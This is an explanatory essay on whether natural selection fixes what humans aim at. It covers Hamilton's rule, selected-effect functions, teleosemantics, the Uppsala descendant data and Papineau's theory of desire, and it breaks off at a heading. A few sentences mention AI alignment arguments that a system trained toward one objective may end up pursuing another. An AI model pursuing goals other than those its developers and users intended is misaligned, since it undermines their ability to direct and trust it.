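# Contraception, inclusive fitness and whether selection history fixes what humans and trained AI systems aim at

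## What are inclusive fitness, selected-effect functions and teleosemantics?

A man and a woman live together and are healthy and, as far as they know, fertile. They have sex, knowing that it can lead to pregnancy, and use contraception because they never want children. All of their ancestors reproduced, with largely the same bodies and desires that the couple inherited.

This makes the couple a problem for anyone who thinks natural selection settles what organisms aim at. Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits spread when their bearers, or their bearers' relatives, leave more offspring than rivals without those traits. If hearts are for pumping because pumping helped pass on the genes for hearts, then by the same reasoning sexual desire seems to be for having children, which the couple take steps to prevent. Perhaps they are failing at an aim they don't know they have,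 or perhaps something in them has gone wrong. Or perhaps selection explains how they came to have desires but leaves open what they desire. People also cite contraception in arguments about artificial intelligence, as evidence that a system trained towards one objective may end up pursuing another.

Answering this question requires inclusive fitness, a measure from evolutionary biology, and two ideas from philosophy. The selected-effect account of function explains what traits are for, and teleosemantics builds on that account to explain what mental states are about.

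### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Until the 1960s, nearly all mathematical models of selection did not allow for the evolution of traits that, on average, left their bearers with fewer offspring and benefited others. The biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, accounted for such traits by tracking copies of genes. A gene that disposes an animal to help its sister can spread even if helping somewhat reduces the animal's own number of offspring, because the sister may well carry a copy of the same gene.

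The chance that a relative carries a copy of a gene depends on relatedness, written *r*. This is the fraction of one individual's genes that one can expect to find in another because both inherited them from a common ancestor. Without inbreeding, *r* is 1/2 between parent and child and between full siblings, so a woman is as closely related to her full sister as to her daughter. It is 1/4 between half-siblings or between aunt and niece, and 1/8 between first cousins.

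Inclusive fitness is the reproduction an individual would achieve without others' help, plus the individual's effects on relatives' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Hamilton described it as personal fitness "first stripped and then augmented". Stripping removes any reproduction due to the individual's social surroundings. If a grandmother's help lets her son raise a third child he could not otherwise have raised, that child counts toward her inclusive fitness, not his. Augmenting adds only the individual's own effects on relatives' reproduction, so a woman gets no credit for ten nieces who would all have been born without her.

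From this the condition for helping to spread follows in two lines. Let an act cost the helper *c* offspring and bring a relative of relatedness *r* an extra *b* offspring. The helper's inclusive fitness changes by *rb* − *c*, so selection favours the tendency to help when

*rb* > *c*.

This is Hamilton's rule. Hamilton wrote it as a ratio, in which the recipient's gain divided by the actor's loss must exceed 1/*r*. A full sibling must therefore gain more than twice what the actor loses, a half-sibling more than four times, and a first cousin more than eight times. His example of an act that could plausibly meet this condition is a bird's alarm call, which makes the caller a little more conspicuous to a predator but saves an unsuspecting neighbour from a much larger danger.

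Suppose the woman in the couple has a full sister. The woman moves in next door to her, minds her children and lends her money, and as a result the sister has two more daughters than she otherwise would have. Each niece carries, on average, a quarter of the woman's genes by common descent, while a child of her own would have carried half. The two extra nieces therefore count as much as one child, so if the woman had exactly one fewer child because she helped, her gain equals her loss.

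Hamilton's rule gives the same result if *r* is the relatedness between the sisters, 1/2, because the rule counts the *sister's* reproduction. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, *rb* = 1 = *c*, which is a tie, and a third niece would make helping the better option. Using 1/4, the relatedness to the nieces, while still counting the woman's own child as a whole unit would wrongly imply that she needed four nieces to equal one child of her own.

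So having no children does not by itself prove low inclusive fitness. We can calculate how much people without children would have to help their kin to make up the difference, but we need evidence to know whether they do.

Hamilton acknowledged several limits to his model. It covers only organisms that reproduce once, at the end of a fixed period, and it treats the effects of neighbours as simple additions and subtractions. Its use of relatedness is a good approximation only when selection is slow. He proved that average inclusive fitness in the population always rises when individuals only benefit one another. When they may also harm one another, he could show only that each generation changes in a direction that would at first increase this average, though the change may go too far to produce an increase.

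For the couple, it matters more that the theory predicts which hereditary tendencies will become common but does not specify what goes on inside an animal, including what it aims at. Hamilton wrote that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". In the companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), he likewise wrote that an individual will *seem* to value its neighbours' fitness according to how closely they are related to it. A gene for calling at the sight of a hawk spreads under the same conditions whether or not the bird thinks about its relatives. The step from "selection favoured this tendency because it raised inclusive fitness" to "the creature aims at inclusive fitness" therefore needs a separate argument.

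### What a trait is for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound. Pumping is their function, but the sound is not, even though doctors find it useful. The selected-effect theory of function explains this difference by history. Hearts exist today because pumping blood helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, whereas the sound did not.

In *Functions as Selected Effects*, the philosopher Karen Neander (1991) defined the proper function of a trait as the effect for which natural selection selected it. Her fuller definition, paraphrased from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), is that a part of an organism has the function of doing whatever earlier parts of the same type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and thereby caused selection to favour the genes behind the part.

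In that definition, inclusive fitness is the test an effect must pass to become a function. Pumping passes because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more offspring and kin than those whose hearts pumped badly, while thumping fails because it made no difference. The heart's function is therefore pumping, not "raising inclusive fitness", just as a doctor's job is not passing exams, even though medical school has an entrance exam.

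This is slightly too simple, because a heart does more than one useful thing. It pumps blood around the body, which feeds the tissues and so keeps the animal alive. Ruth Millikan, whose work did as much as Neander's to establish this way of thinking, holds in *Biofunctions* (2021) that most traits have a series of functions, some nearer and some further off, each of which helps to bring about the next. She doubts that any biological device has a single function that counts as *the* function. Her view raises the question of how far along the series one can go before reaching "leaves more descendants". Philosophers disagree about whether the far members should be called functions at all. The answer matters a great deal for desires, though little for hearts.

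The test also depends on what earlier hearts, ovaries or appetites did, so a trait does not lose its function as soon as it stops contributing to fitness. But it can lose that function eventually. Penguins' flippers and emus' wings descend from limbs that selection favoured for flight, and nobody thinks they are for flying now. The philosophers Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore tied functions to *recent* selection. Their followers have not agreed on how recent it must be. But cheap and reliable contraception has been widespread for only a few generations, so human reproductive traits would have already lost their old functions only if the theory counted nothing but very recent selection.

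Because the definition depends on ancestry, it also implies that a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. A heart damaged by disease is a heart because its owner inherited the genes for it from ancestors whose hearts pumped, whatever it can do now. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) makes this the main argument for the historical approach. Every category of things that we name for what they do has broken members, such as can openers that will not open cans, and any theory has to explain why they belong. Descent from things that performed the function explains all these cases. Resemblance to working members does not, because a piece of driftwood can look exactly like an oar without being one. Nor does what such things usually do, since most mating displays may well attract no mate.

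The main rival account, which Robert Cummins proposed in 1975, has a different implication for the damaged heart. It defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of a larger system, where the investigator chooses which capacity to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), this means that a heart that cannot keep up the circulation because of a hole in its septum lacks the function rather than malfunctioning. Cummins accepted this result deliberately, and Millikan regards his notion as legitimate for explaining how a system works. But it cannot settle whether people who use contraception are malfunctioning, because by itself it sets no standard for how they should work. Someone who thinks biology needs no other notion of function should therefore regard the question as empty.

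The historical approach has problems of its own, and Millikan openly acknowledges the strangest. Suppose scattered molecules came together by accident to form an exact double of a living person. The double's heart would beat like the original's, but on her definition it would have no function because it has no ancestry. She compares it to fool's gold, which looks like gold but lacks its underlying nature. Her other reply seems stronger. She argues that nothing remotely as complex as a person has ever formed this way, so the definition has odd consequences only in a world that is not ours.

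A more recent criticism concerns real cases. People who ascribe a function to a trait generally mean to explain why the trait exists. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, argue that functions explain this only under restrictive assumptions, above all that the environment of selection stays uniform. Often it doesn't, because selection itself changes the environment. For instance, a trait may become less advantageous as it becomes more common. Saying that the trait exists because of what it does then leaves out the most important part of the explanation. They add that the assumptions are least likely to hold in the evolution of representations, which is where philosophers most want to use the theory. The objection is probably not a problem for the functions of hearts, but it is more serious for beliefs and desires, so anyone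 who infers the couple's desires from the history of selection is relying on the theory where it may be weakest.

### How a mental state can be about something

Beliefs can be false and desires can go unsatisfied. Both facts are hard to explain if the mind is part of nature, since brain states are physical events, and physical events are not ordinarily right or wrong about anything.

The simple proposal that a mental state is about whatever causes it cannot explain how a thought can be false. Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her thought is about whatever causes thoughts of that type, then small foxes are among the causes, and she is thinking "there is a cat or a small fox". That thought is true, and by the same reasoning so is every other thought.

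Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which what a mental state is about depends on functions, usually selected-effect functions. These theories are attractive because they can explain misrepresentation. An item can have a function and fail to perform it, as the damaged heart does. Likewise, if a state has the function of corresponding to cats, it may occur when no cat is there, and then it misrepresents. Millikan draws this comparison directly, holding that the mark of mental states is that they can be false or unsatisfied, just as the mark of things with functions is that they may not fulfil them.

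The standard example is a frog. When something small, dark and moving crosses its field of view, the frog's visual system produces a signal, and its prey-catching system responds by shooting out the tongue. On Millikan's account, what the signal represents depends on the system that uses it. Prey-catching systems spread among ancestral frogs because they supplied food. For the tongue to bring in a meal on those occasions, there had to be food where it struck when the signal occurred. So the signal means, roughly, "food there". If an experimenter flicks an inedible pellet past and the frog snaps at it, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as food, even though its eyes and nerves are working normally.

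Success doesn't have to be frequent for this to work. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive. The slap means danger even if many slaps are false alarms, as long as diving after the true ones saved enough beavers in the past to keep the behavior going.

Desires can be treated similarly, but with the direction reversed. A belief ought to match how things are, in the sense of "ought" that goes with functions, whereas a desire has the function of changing how things are. On this approach, a desire's satisfaction condition, the state of affairs that must come about for it to be satisfied, is roughly whatever the desire has the function of bringing about. If sexual desire has the function of bringing about children, then perhaps the couple's sexual desire is really a desire for children, whatever they would say they want.

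The theory does not force that conclusion, but it does not easily rule it out either, because a function can be described in terms of nearer or more distant effects. The philosopher Fred Dretske raised this difficulty with the example of certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them along the earth's magnetic field, and so down into the oxygen-poor sediment where they thrive. If a bar magnet is held above them, they swim up to their deaths. This looks like a clear case of natural error, but that depends on how the magnets' function is described. If it is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the bacteria were misled, but if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, the magnets worked and the bacteria were merely unlucky. Selection favoured reaching the sediment by way of following the field, much as it favoured producing offspring by way of sex.

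According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of these theories recognise functions that come from learning or the spread of customs as well as from evolution. Millikan's theory also allows a new item to take its function from the function of the mechanism that produced it. Most human concepts plausibly get their content in one of these other ways. No ancestor had the concept of a contraceptive pill, so a desire to take one cannot owe its content to selection among ancestors who had that same desire.

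### Standards without obligations

Defenders of this kind of theory don't use "proper", "function" and "malfunction" to praise or blame anyone, including the couple, though the words can sound that way. Millikan uses "proper" in the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own". She calls functions normative, but by a norm she means any measure from which things can depart, so even an average counts. "Ought" can also be used without prescribing anything, as in "it ought to be sunny tomorrow".

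The fact that a trait has a certain function does not imply anything about what anybody ought to do, unless one adds a further premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of teleosemantics may all agree on this. They have good reason to, because they are trying to explain meaning and error in terms of plain facts about history. If those facts already included obligations, the explanation would rely on something at least as puzzling as meaning and error.

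Even if human ovaries have the function of producing eggs that become children, and sexual desire has the function of leading to conception, it doesn't follow that a couple who use contraception are doing wrong. That conclusion also requires the premise that people ought to use their organs and appetites for whatever those were selected for. This is a moral claim and needs a moral defence, which the history of selection doesn't provide. The same premise would count equally against celibate priests and in favour of some harmful behaviour.

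### Wants, functions and faults

Much of the confusion about contraception comes from treating three separate questions as one: what people want, what their traits are for, and whether anything in them is malfunctioning.

What people want depends on the internal states that guide their choices. Selection is relevant only if it helps determine the content of those states, as teleosemantics holds, and then only in the way the best version of that theory specifies.

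On the selected-effect theory, a trait's function depends on what its predecessors did. Hearts and kidneys have functions but no desires. People want many things that none of their organs evolved to supply, such as a quiet weekend or a win over a rival football club.

A trait can fail to perform its function without being broken, because whether it is broken depends on its own condition. Millikan distinguishes a deaf ear, which cannot perform its function of enabling hearing, from an item that fails because its surroundings no longer contain something its ancestors relied on. For example, a drowning swimmer's lungs deliver no oxygen when they are full of seawater, even though the lungs may have been healthy.

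Suppose another couple have been trying for a baby for years but cannot conceive because the woman's fallopian tubes are blocked. Neither couple has children, but only the second couple want them. The tubes have the same function in both women, but the second woman's can no longer perform it. If the first couple have a comparable malfunction, it would have to lie in how their desires formed, and counting births could not reveal it.

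## Do people pursue inclusive fitness?

People pursue inclusive fitness, in the sense used here, if something in them, conscious or not, represents fitness and guides what they do. The childless couple might be pursuing it successfully, in some way that a count of their own children misses. They might be pursuing it badly. Or they might want other things, such as sex, company and free time, which led to children only until people could reliably prevent conception.

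People may have small families because they pursue inclusive fitness badly or because they pursue something else. Those who pursue it badly would switch to a better method once they learned of one, while those with a different aim would have no such reason to. In the same way, a weak chess player who is trying to win will gladly take back a blunder, but a father who is letting his daughter win will not.

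People who pursued fitness skilfully would use contraception only when preventing a birth left them or their relatives with more surviving descendants in the long run. People who pursued it clumsily would also use contraception at other times by mistake, but would stop once they understood that it was reducing their fitness. People who wanted other things would use it whenever a baby would get in the way, and would have little interest in learning how many descendants they would have in the long run.

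Sperm donation should distinguish the hypotheses more clearly, because other people go through the pregnancy and raise the child. A man who pursued fitness skilfully would pay to donate. One who pursued it clumsily might never have thought of donating, but would be delighted when somebody suggested it. A man who wanted other things might donate for money or out of kindness, or might not bother. Much the same is true of women and egg donation, though donating eggs is more of an ordeal.

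Someone who pursued inclusive fitness skilfully would adopt a relative's child but hardly ever a stranger's. If they pursued it clumsily, they might adopt a stranger's child they mistook for a relative, and would regret it once they learned of the mistake. People who simply want to raise a child could adopt one knowing that the child is unrelated to them.

### Adaptations and fitness

In the 1980s several researchers, often called Darwinian anthropologists, studied whether human customs increased people's reproduction. J. H. Crook and S. J. Crook, for instance, predicted that people try "consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success". They compared births among Tibetans in polyandrous marriages, in which several husbands share a wife, to births among other Tibetans, and concluded that polyandry raised fitness in some circumstances. Robin Dunbar suggested that a single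 underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity, might explain the variety of social behaviour within a species.

The anthropologist Donald Symons thought this approach rested on a confusion. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990), he distinguished a trait that is an *adaptation*, because past selection shaped it for some function, from a trait that is *adaptive*, because it raises reproduction now. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it helps anybody reproduce today. Even if fever evolved to fight infection, people with the highest fevers may well have fewer children, because they were the most seriously ill. Counting offspring is therefore a poor way to find out what a trait is for or how a mind works.

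Symons also argued, following the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, that no brain could work by a general rule of maximising fitness, just as no chess program could work with only the instruction "win". But real chess programs contain much more than that instruction, and it is still natural to describe them as aiming to win. So the argument rules out a mind that has only the goal of fitness, but not one that also has many specialised ways of pursuing it. Whether human minds are like that depends on evidence about people.

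One of Symons's examples was the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which clearly harmed their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, just to get enough to last twelve hours. Men who smoked heavily ended up poorer, and poorer men were less likely to find wives. Symons complained that a Darwinian anthropologist would look for some hidden reproductive benefit, which he saw no reason to expect. Smoking acts on brain mechanisms that evolved before people smoked, and we may learn something about those mechanisms from the habit.

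Tooby and Cosmides (1992) write in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", as quoted in *Adaptation Executors*, an entry on a website for AI alignment research. An organism executes an adaptation when it does what an inherited mechanism disposes it to do in its present circumstances, whether or not this still produces the result that once favoured the mechanism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays made the phrase familiar to people who worry about AI, used the example of taste buds, which suit ancestors who were often short of calories but now operate where shops are full of cheap chocolate.

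Darwinian anthropologists found so much that looked like the pursuit of fitness because they often worked in small-scale societies, where food, status and sex still tended to bring more surviving children. Napoleon Chagnon found that Yanomamo men who had killed had more offspring, on average, than men of the same age who had not. But men who cared only about their reputations could produce that result just as well as men trying to spread their genes. Both hypotheses fit where desires still have their old effects, but they make different predictions under new conditions, such as cheap contraception. Symons thought the evidence from those conditions plainly counted against the pursuit of fitness. Most people in industrial societies have far fewer children than they could, and they know it, because they have all met a couple much like themselves with a very large family.

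### Why fewer births can mean more descendants

Contraception alone proves little, however. Having fewer children, or having them further apart, can leave a couple with more descendants. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, describe the trade-off as one of dividing a fixed income among offspring. Suppose parents have resources *R* and spend *x* on each child, so that they can afford *R*/*x* children. If a child who receives *x* has a probability *s*(*x*) of growing up and reproducing, the expected number who do so is

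(*R*/*x*) × *s*(*x*).

Parents who spend more on each child can raise fewer children, but each child is more likely to grow up to reproduce. Suppose that chance is 40% for each child in a family of six, 75% in a family of four and 95% in a family of two. On average, six children would then yield 2.4 reproducing adults, four would yield 3 and two would yield 1.9. A couple who aimed at fitness would therefore stop at four, and would want contraception to avoid having more.

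This sort of trade-off occurs in practice. Many birds adjust the number of eggs they lay, which tends to maximise how many surviving young they produce over a lifetime. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) reported evidence that Finns of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries faced a trade-off between the number of offspring and their success. The clergy had a legal duty to record births and deaths, so the researchers could count each woman's grandchildren as well as her children. The study period ends before modern health care reached Finland.

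Modern parents might be making the same calculation over a longer period. Perhaps a couple with one well-educated, prosperous child will have more great-great-grandchildren than a couple with five children. Several theorists have built models in which this happens. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists have generally assumed from low fertility and widespread childlessness that people in industrial societies do not maximise fitness, and much of the early work on whether low fertility could increase long-term fitness was theoretical. Settling the question required following families for several generations.

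### Counting descendants in Albuquerque and Uppsala

Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and two colleagues had already run a shorter test in 1995 with men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They found that men with fewer children did not have children who reproduced more, and Kaplan and colleagues later cited the study as evidence that modern fertility does not maximise fitness. The study was limited because it sampled only men, recruited them opportunistically, and followed them no further than their children's generation.

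Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, had much better data. They started with all live births at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, then excluded people they could not trace and those who emigrated permanently before the age of 60. They used national registers to find the biological descendants of the remaining 13,672 people up to the end of 2009, by which time many great-grandchildren were being born and the first great-great-grandchildren had appeared.

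For each cohort member they estimated long-term fitness by adding up the expected future births of every living descendant, each weighted by relatedness:

*W* = Σ *r* × *v*.

Here *v* is the number of further children a descendant could expect, given his or her sex, age and number of children so far, and *r* is 1/2 for a child, 1/4 for a grandchild, 1/8 for a great-grandchild and so on. So a childless 25-year-old granddaughter adds a fair amount to the total, while a 70-year-old son adds almost nothing.

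Small families did bring advantages. After allowing for their parents' social position, cohort members from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and family incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than those from families of seven or more. Most of these advantages persisted among their own children and grandchildren. The advantages were largest in families that were already well off.

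But none of this led to more descendants. If having a moderate number of children produced the most descendants, a graph of descendants against number of children would rise to a peak and then fall. Goodman and colleagues found a nearly straight line across the whole range, whether they counted grandchildren, great-grandchildren or estimated fitness, and whether the cohort members came from richer or poorer families. The number of children correlated with estimated fitness at 0.84. Some correlation was inevitable, since people without children have no descendants, so the straightness of the line is better evidence than the correlation. Cohort members averaged 1.7 children, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants.

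The formula for dividing resources suggests why. When nearly every child survives and can afford to have a family, *s*(*x*) hardly rises with extra spending, and the parents with the most children have the most grandchildren. School fees and piano lessons may be well worth paying for, but they don't give parents more descendants.

The study has limits. Parents of five were presumably those best able to cope with five, so the line may make large families look slightly better than they would have been for everyone else. The study covers one part of one country with a generous welfare state. It also measures only direct descendants, whereas inclusive fitness includes help to relatives. An essay in *Discover* considers the suggestion that celibate people more than make up for their lack of children by raising large broods of nieces and nephews, and finds it strained. If a childless woman gave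 up two children, her help would have to give her siblings four extra children, in a cohort where few people had four in total. She might manage that, but it can't be what usually happens.

So people in societies like Sweden's are not pursuing fitness skilfully. Much of humanity lives in such societies. Goodman and colleagues noted in 2012 that fertility was already below the replacement level for more than half the world's population. But births alone do not show what people want. Kaplan and colleagues argue that many educated people have fewer children than they would like, because they spend years on training and on finding a suitable partner while their fertility declines. Parents might also sincerely believe that one child at a good school is the surest way to a long line of descendants, and the Swedish registers do not rule this out.

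### What would somebody who wanted fitness accept?

We can test whether people aim at inclusive fitness and miss, or never aimed at it, by asking what changes they would accept to increase it. The AI researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) proposed several such tests in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, as a preliminary to an argument about AI. In one, a surgeon offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that does more efficiently whatever that enjoyment did for your ancestors' reproduction. Most people would refuse, even if the surgeon also corrected for any resulting loss of attractiveness to mates.

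Soares also asks whether parents, who love their children, care that their children have genomes. Suppose a son or daughter could move into a computer and go on thinking, joking and calling home, but without any DNA. The parents would have lost nearly everything as measured by copies of their genes, but Soares expects that most would not see it that way. Another of his questions is whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would gladly agree.

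These thought experiments show only what people say or feel when they reflect. The Darwinian anthropologists never claimed that people pursue fitness consciously, and some of them held that we pursue it better without knowing. People could therefore reject the offers in these thought experiments and still have a hidden motive. They may also refuse brain surgery because they distrust the stranger offering it. The Swedish figures are much stronger evidence against a hidden motive because they record what people did. An unconscious drive towards fitness could have affected some sixty years of family decisions, yet families stayed small throughout.

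Sperm banks pay donors, whereas donors who pursued inclusive fitness would pay the banks. In the comments on Soares's post, Martin Randall pointed out that this evidence is weaker than it looks. He reported that banks accept only 1–10% of applicants, that customers pass over many of those accepted, and that the rules about abstaining before each donation make it harder to keep a partner. These obstacles would explain why a man who wanted as many children as possible might fail as a donor, but not why so few men apply or why those who never apply feel no regret. The *Discover* essay cites only a few exceptions, including a fertility doctor who secretly inseminated patients with his own semen.

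Rob Bensinger suggested that if having many poor children with few options left more descendants than having two happy ones, parents who wanted fitness should at least be tempted to do it. The Swedish results come close to this case, since members of larger families did worse at school and earned less but left no fewer descendants. Parents who learned of those results would probably still care how well their children did at school.

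Adoption fits the same pattern. Some couples cannot conceive because the woman's fallopian tubes are blocked. If they wanted inclusive fitness, their best remaining option would be to put their money and time into helping their siblings have more children. Many instead adopt a baby they know is unrelated and are very happy, because they wanted a child to bring up.

### Is selection favouring the wish for children?

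Shoshannah Tekofsky disagreed with Soares in the comments. She knew people, mostly women, who made every major life decision with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. Some gave up fertile years to wait for a better partner, and others put their own health or finances in order first. She accepted that such people are a minority, but attributed this to the speed of recent change. In her view, sexual desire was an excellent stand-in for a desire to reproduce until birth control separated sex from reproduction. She argued that in a few generations, the people alive will be the descendants of those who wanted children regardless of their sex drive, so selection is now acting directly on the wish for children.

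Her examples show that some people organise their lives around having a family, but not that those people want inclusive fitness. Thomas Kwa observed that a woman who plans her life around raising children well does not usually donate eggs, try to get round the limits on donation, or urge her male relatives to donate sperm. Devoted mothers also do not generally regard two extra nieces as a fair exchange for a daughter, although the two are equivalent in Hamilton's accounting.

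Tekofsky expanded her reply into an essay, which she later marked as deprecated, thanking commenters for showing her that people were using different definitions of an optimiser. She had counted as an optimiser anyone who does the best they can within the limits of their fears and circumstances. That is a reasonable use of the word, but even then, people optimise for fitness only if fitness is what they are trying their best to achieve. Her retraction doesn't affect her forecast about selection, which should be considered separately.

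Selection can strengthen the wish for children only if people who want children more have more of them, and if the difference is passed on through genes. Contraception makes the first condition very likely, but the second is harder to establish. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that parents' and children's family sizes tend to correlate positively. It describes an early study of the British upper classes that compared the family sizes of mothers and daughters. The correlation ranged from 0.04 in a mixed group of 4,418 pairs to 0.21 in 1,000 pairs from the peerage and baronetage whose marriages had all lasted at least fifteen years.

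Heritability is the share of the variation between people that is due to genetic differences, so it is not the same as a correlation of this kind. Because a mother passes on half her genes, heritability in the simplest genetic model is twice the mother–daughter correlation, or between 0.08 and 0.42 here. These values are probably too high for the group studied, since mothers and daughters also share religion, money and ideas about the proper size of a family. But wishes may have more influence on family size now that couples can act on them. The Uppsala cohort gives little support for a strong effect. After adjustment for other differences, people from families of seven or more had only about 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from families of one or two, which was not statistically distinguishable from no difference.

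Even the higher values do not imply rapid change. In the standard equation for selection on a trait that varies by degrees, the change per generation is

*R* = *h*² × *S*,

where *h*² is heritability and *S* is how far the average parent, counted once for each child, exceeds the population average (*R* here is the response to selection, not a couple's resources). Suppose that *S* for the wish for children is half a standard deviation, and that the wish is as heritable as the British figures would make family size. The average wish would then take between about five and twenty-five generations to rise by one standard deviation, provided that conditions stayed the same throughout. Tekofsky herself doubted that they would.

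Another commenter, tailcalled, expected that in the very long run selection would produce people who aim at inclusive fitness itself. But selection favours whatever leads to more births in the conditions of the time, and an intense longing for babies would do that even in people who never think about genes. A woman with such a longing might have eight children and not care how many her sister had.

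## Why is every evolved desire not a desire to spread genes?

If a desire's history determines what it is a desire for, people's behaviour may not settle what they want. They may behave as though they want sex and children, not inclusive fitness, but sexual desire spread because it led to descendants, so perhaps it is a desire for descendants. The same reasoning would make hunger, thirst and the fear of heights desires for descendants too.

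The philosopher David Papineau defends a theory of this kind and has offered two arguments that it does not have this result. One is based on how people make decisions, and the other on which failures count as failures of the desire itself.

### Papineau's theory of desire

A desire has many effects, but it is a desire for only some of them. A man who wants an ice cream walks to the shop, gets the ice cream, spoils his supper and stains his shirt, but he did not want the stain. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) proposes that a desire's satisfaction condition is the effect that it is the desire's biological purpose to produce. By "purpose" he means a selected-effect function, though strictly, selection favoured the ability to form desires of that type, and stained shirts played no part in that selection.

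Papineau counts individual learning as selection, so a desire that persists in somebody because its results rewarded them has a purpose too. (A considered wish never to have children is a harder case, since it can hardly have spread by leaving descendants.)

The theory explains desires first and beliefs second, because beliefs have no characteristic results of their own. The belief that a shop is open might send one person in for ice cream and make another, who owes the shopkeeper money, cross the road. A belief's purpose is to help satisfy whatever desires it is combined with, and it is true when circumstances are such that the actions it prompts will satisfy them. If a woman wants food and one of her beliefs sends her to the fridge, that belief is roughly that there is food in the fridge, because there has to be food there for the trip to get her any. Unless the theory settles what she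 wants, it doesn't settle what she believes.

### The chain of effects

Among our ancestors, sexual desire led to intercourse, which sometimes led to conception, birth, a surviving child and so more copies of the parents' genes. Selection favoured the desire because of this whole sequence, which raises the question of what part of it is the desire's purpose.

Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a paper from 1998, compares such a sequence of effects to a concertina, and borrows an example from Neander. A species of mountain antelope has an inherited trait that alters the structure of its haemoglobin. As a result, the antelope takes up more oxygen, can live higher up where there is more food, and has more offspring. Any of these effects would be a reasonable answer to the question of what the trait is for. The same is true of anything that selection or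 training has shaped for its results, including a neural network.

This puzzle differs from the better-known one about the frog. Jerry Fodor asked whether the frog's signal means "fly" or "small black thing", two descriptions of the same object. He thought natural selection could not settle the question because it could not distinguish between descriptions that fit the same situations. Papineau replies that biologists want to know why a trait was advantageous as well as when, so they can ignore descriptions irrelevant to the advantage. But this reply doesn't help with the chain, because each link causes the next and all of them belong in a true account of why the trait spread.

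The last link in the chain, the spread of genes, arguably has the best claim to be what sexual desire is for. The desire would have spread if it had somehow produced offspring without intercourse, but not if it had led only to intercourse that never produced offspring. Yet every inherited desire has the same last link. If they were all for spreading genes, hunger and thirst would be the same desire, and it would be unclear why one leads people to eat and the other to drink. So the theory has to pick an earlier link, and it needs a reason for that choice that doesn't simply repeat what we already think people want.

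### Why selection gave people short-term desires

Papineau argued in 1993 that all desires have the ultimate purpose of passing on genes, but serve it through a particular kind of decision-making system. What each desire is for depends on its role in that system.

Our desires vary because different results are useful at different times, such as food when we are short of it and warmth when we are cold. Our beliefs vary because different means are effective at different times. At any moment we choose the action we believe will satisfy our current desires, without asking which action would leave the most copies of our genes.

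He thinks that aiming directly at passing on genes would have been too mentally demanding for us, and even more so for our ancestors. Somebody choosing between two berry bushes could hardly work out how each would affect their great-grandchildren, but could much more easily tell which had more berries. Food, warmth and sex correlate reasonably well with reproductive success, though not perfectly, since, as he notes, "not all sex leads, or even can lead, to reproduction".

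This is only one of several ways a creature could be built. Papineau imagines "super-rational" beings who have no short-term desires, only the aim of passing on as many genes as possible, and who always choose whatever the available information suggests will achieve it. At the other extreme are insects, which have many fixed routines for meeting immediate needs but can hardly adjust them to new information. People fall between these extremes. They can work out that a new shop round the corner will sell them chocolate, but they go on eating chocolate even when they know that it only makes them fat and does nothing for their reproduction.

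In the 1998 paper, where he calls the imaginary beings "super-brains", Papineau considers the objection that a super-brain would also want ice cream if ice cream were the best available means of reproducing. It would, but it would stop wanting ice cream once it thought that ice cream was bad for its reproductive success, whereas humans tend to keep wanting it even when they think so.

He also explains why these desires are slow to change. Because we desire food, we don't need to calculate at every meal how eating will affect our descendants. If the desire disappeared whenever we doubted its reproductive value, we would have to make that calculation after all. So new information about what helps us reproduce has no immediate effect on what we want. This sometimes makes us reproduce less than we could, but it lets us make decisions in time for them to be useful.

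By the same reasoning, a super-rational woman who started using contraception would lose interest in sex, except perhaps as a way to keep a helpful partner. But real couples often use contraception so that they can keep having sex.

A footnote in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* turns this idea into a test. A desire's specific purpose is the result it would lead us to pursue even if we did not believe that result was a means to anything else. Intercourse passes the test as the purpose of sexual desire because people pursue it even when they know it will not produce a child. Conception fails because sexual desire alone does not lead anyone to visit a fertility clinic. The couple with the blocked fallopian tubes may well visit one, and may be glad to conceive by a procedure that involves no sex.

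This test hardly seems to depend on history, because it concerns what a desire does now when beliefs change. A creature assembled yesterday with the same brain would get the same results. Papineau holds that selection designed different desires to serve one end in different ways, and that the test reveals this design. History then explains why people have this kind of system, but how the system works determines where the chain stops.

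### Specific functions

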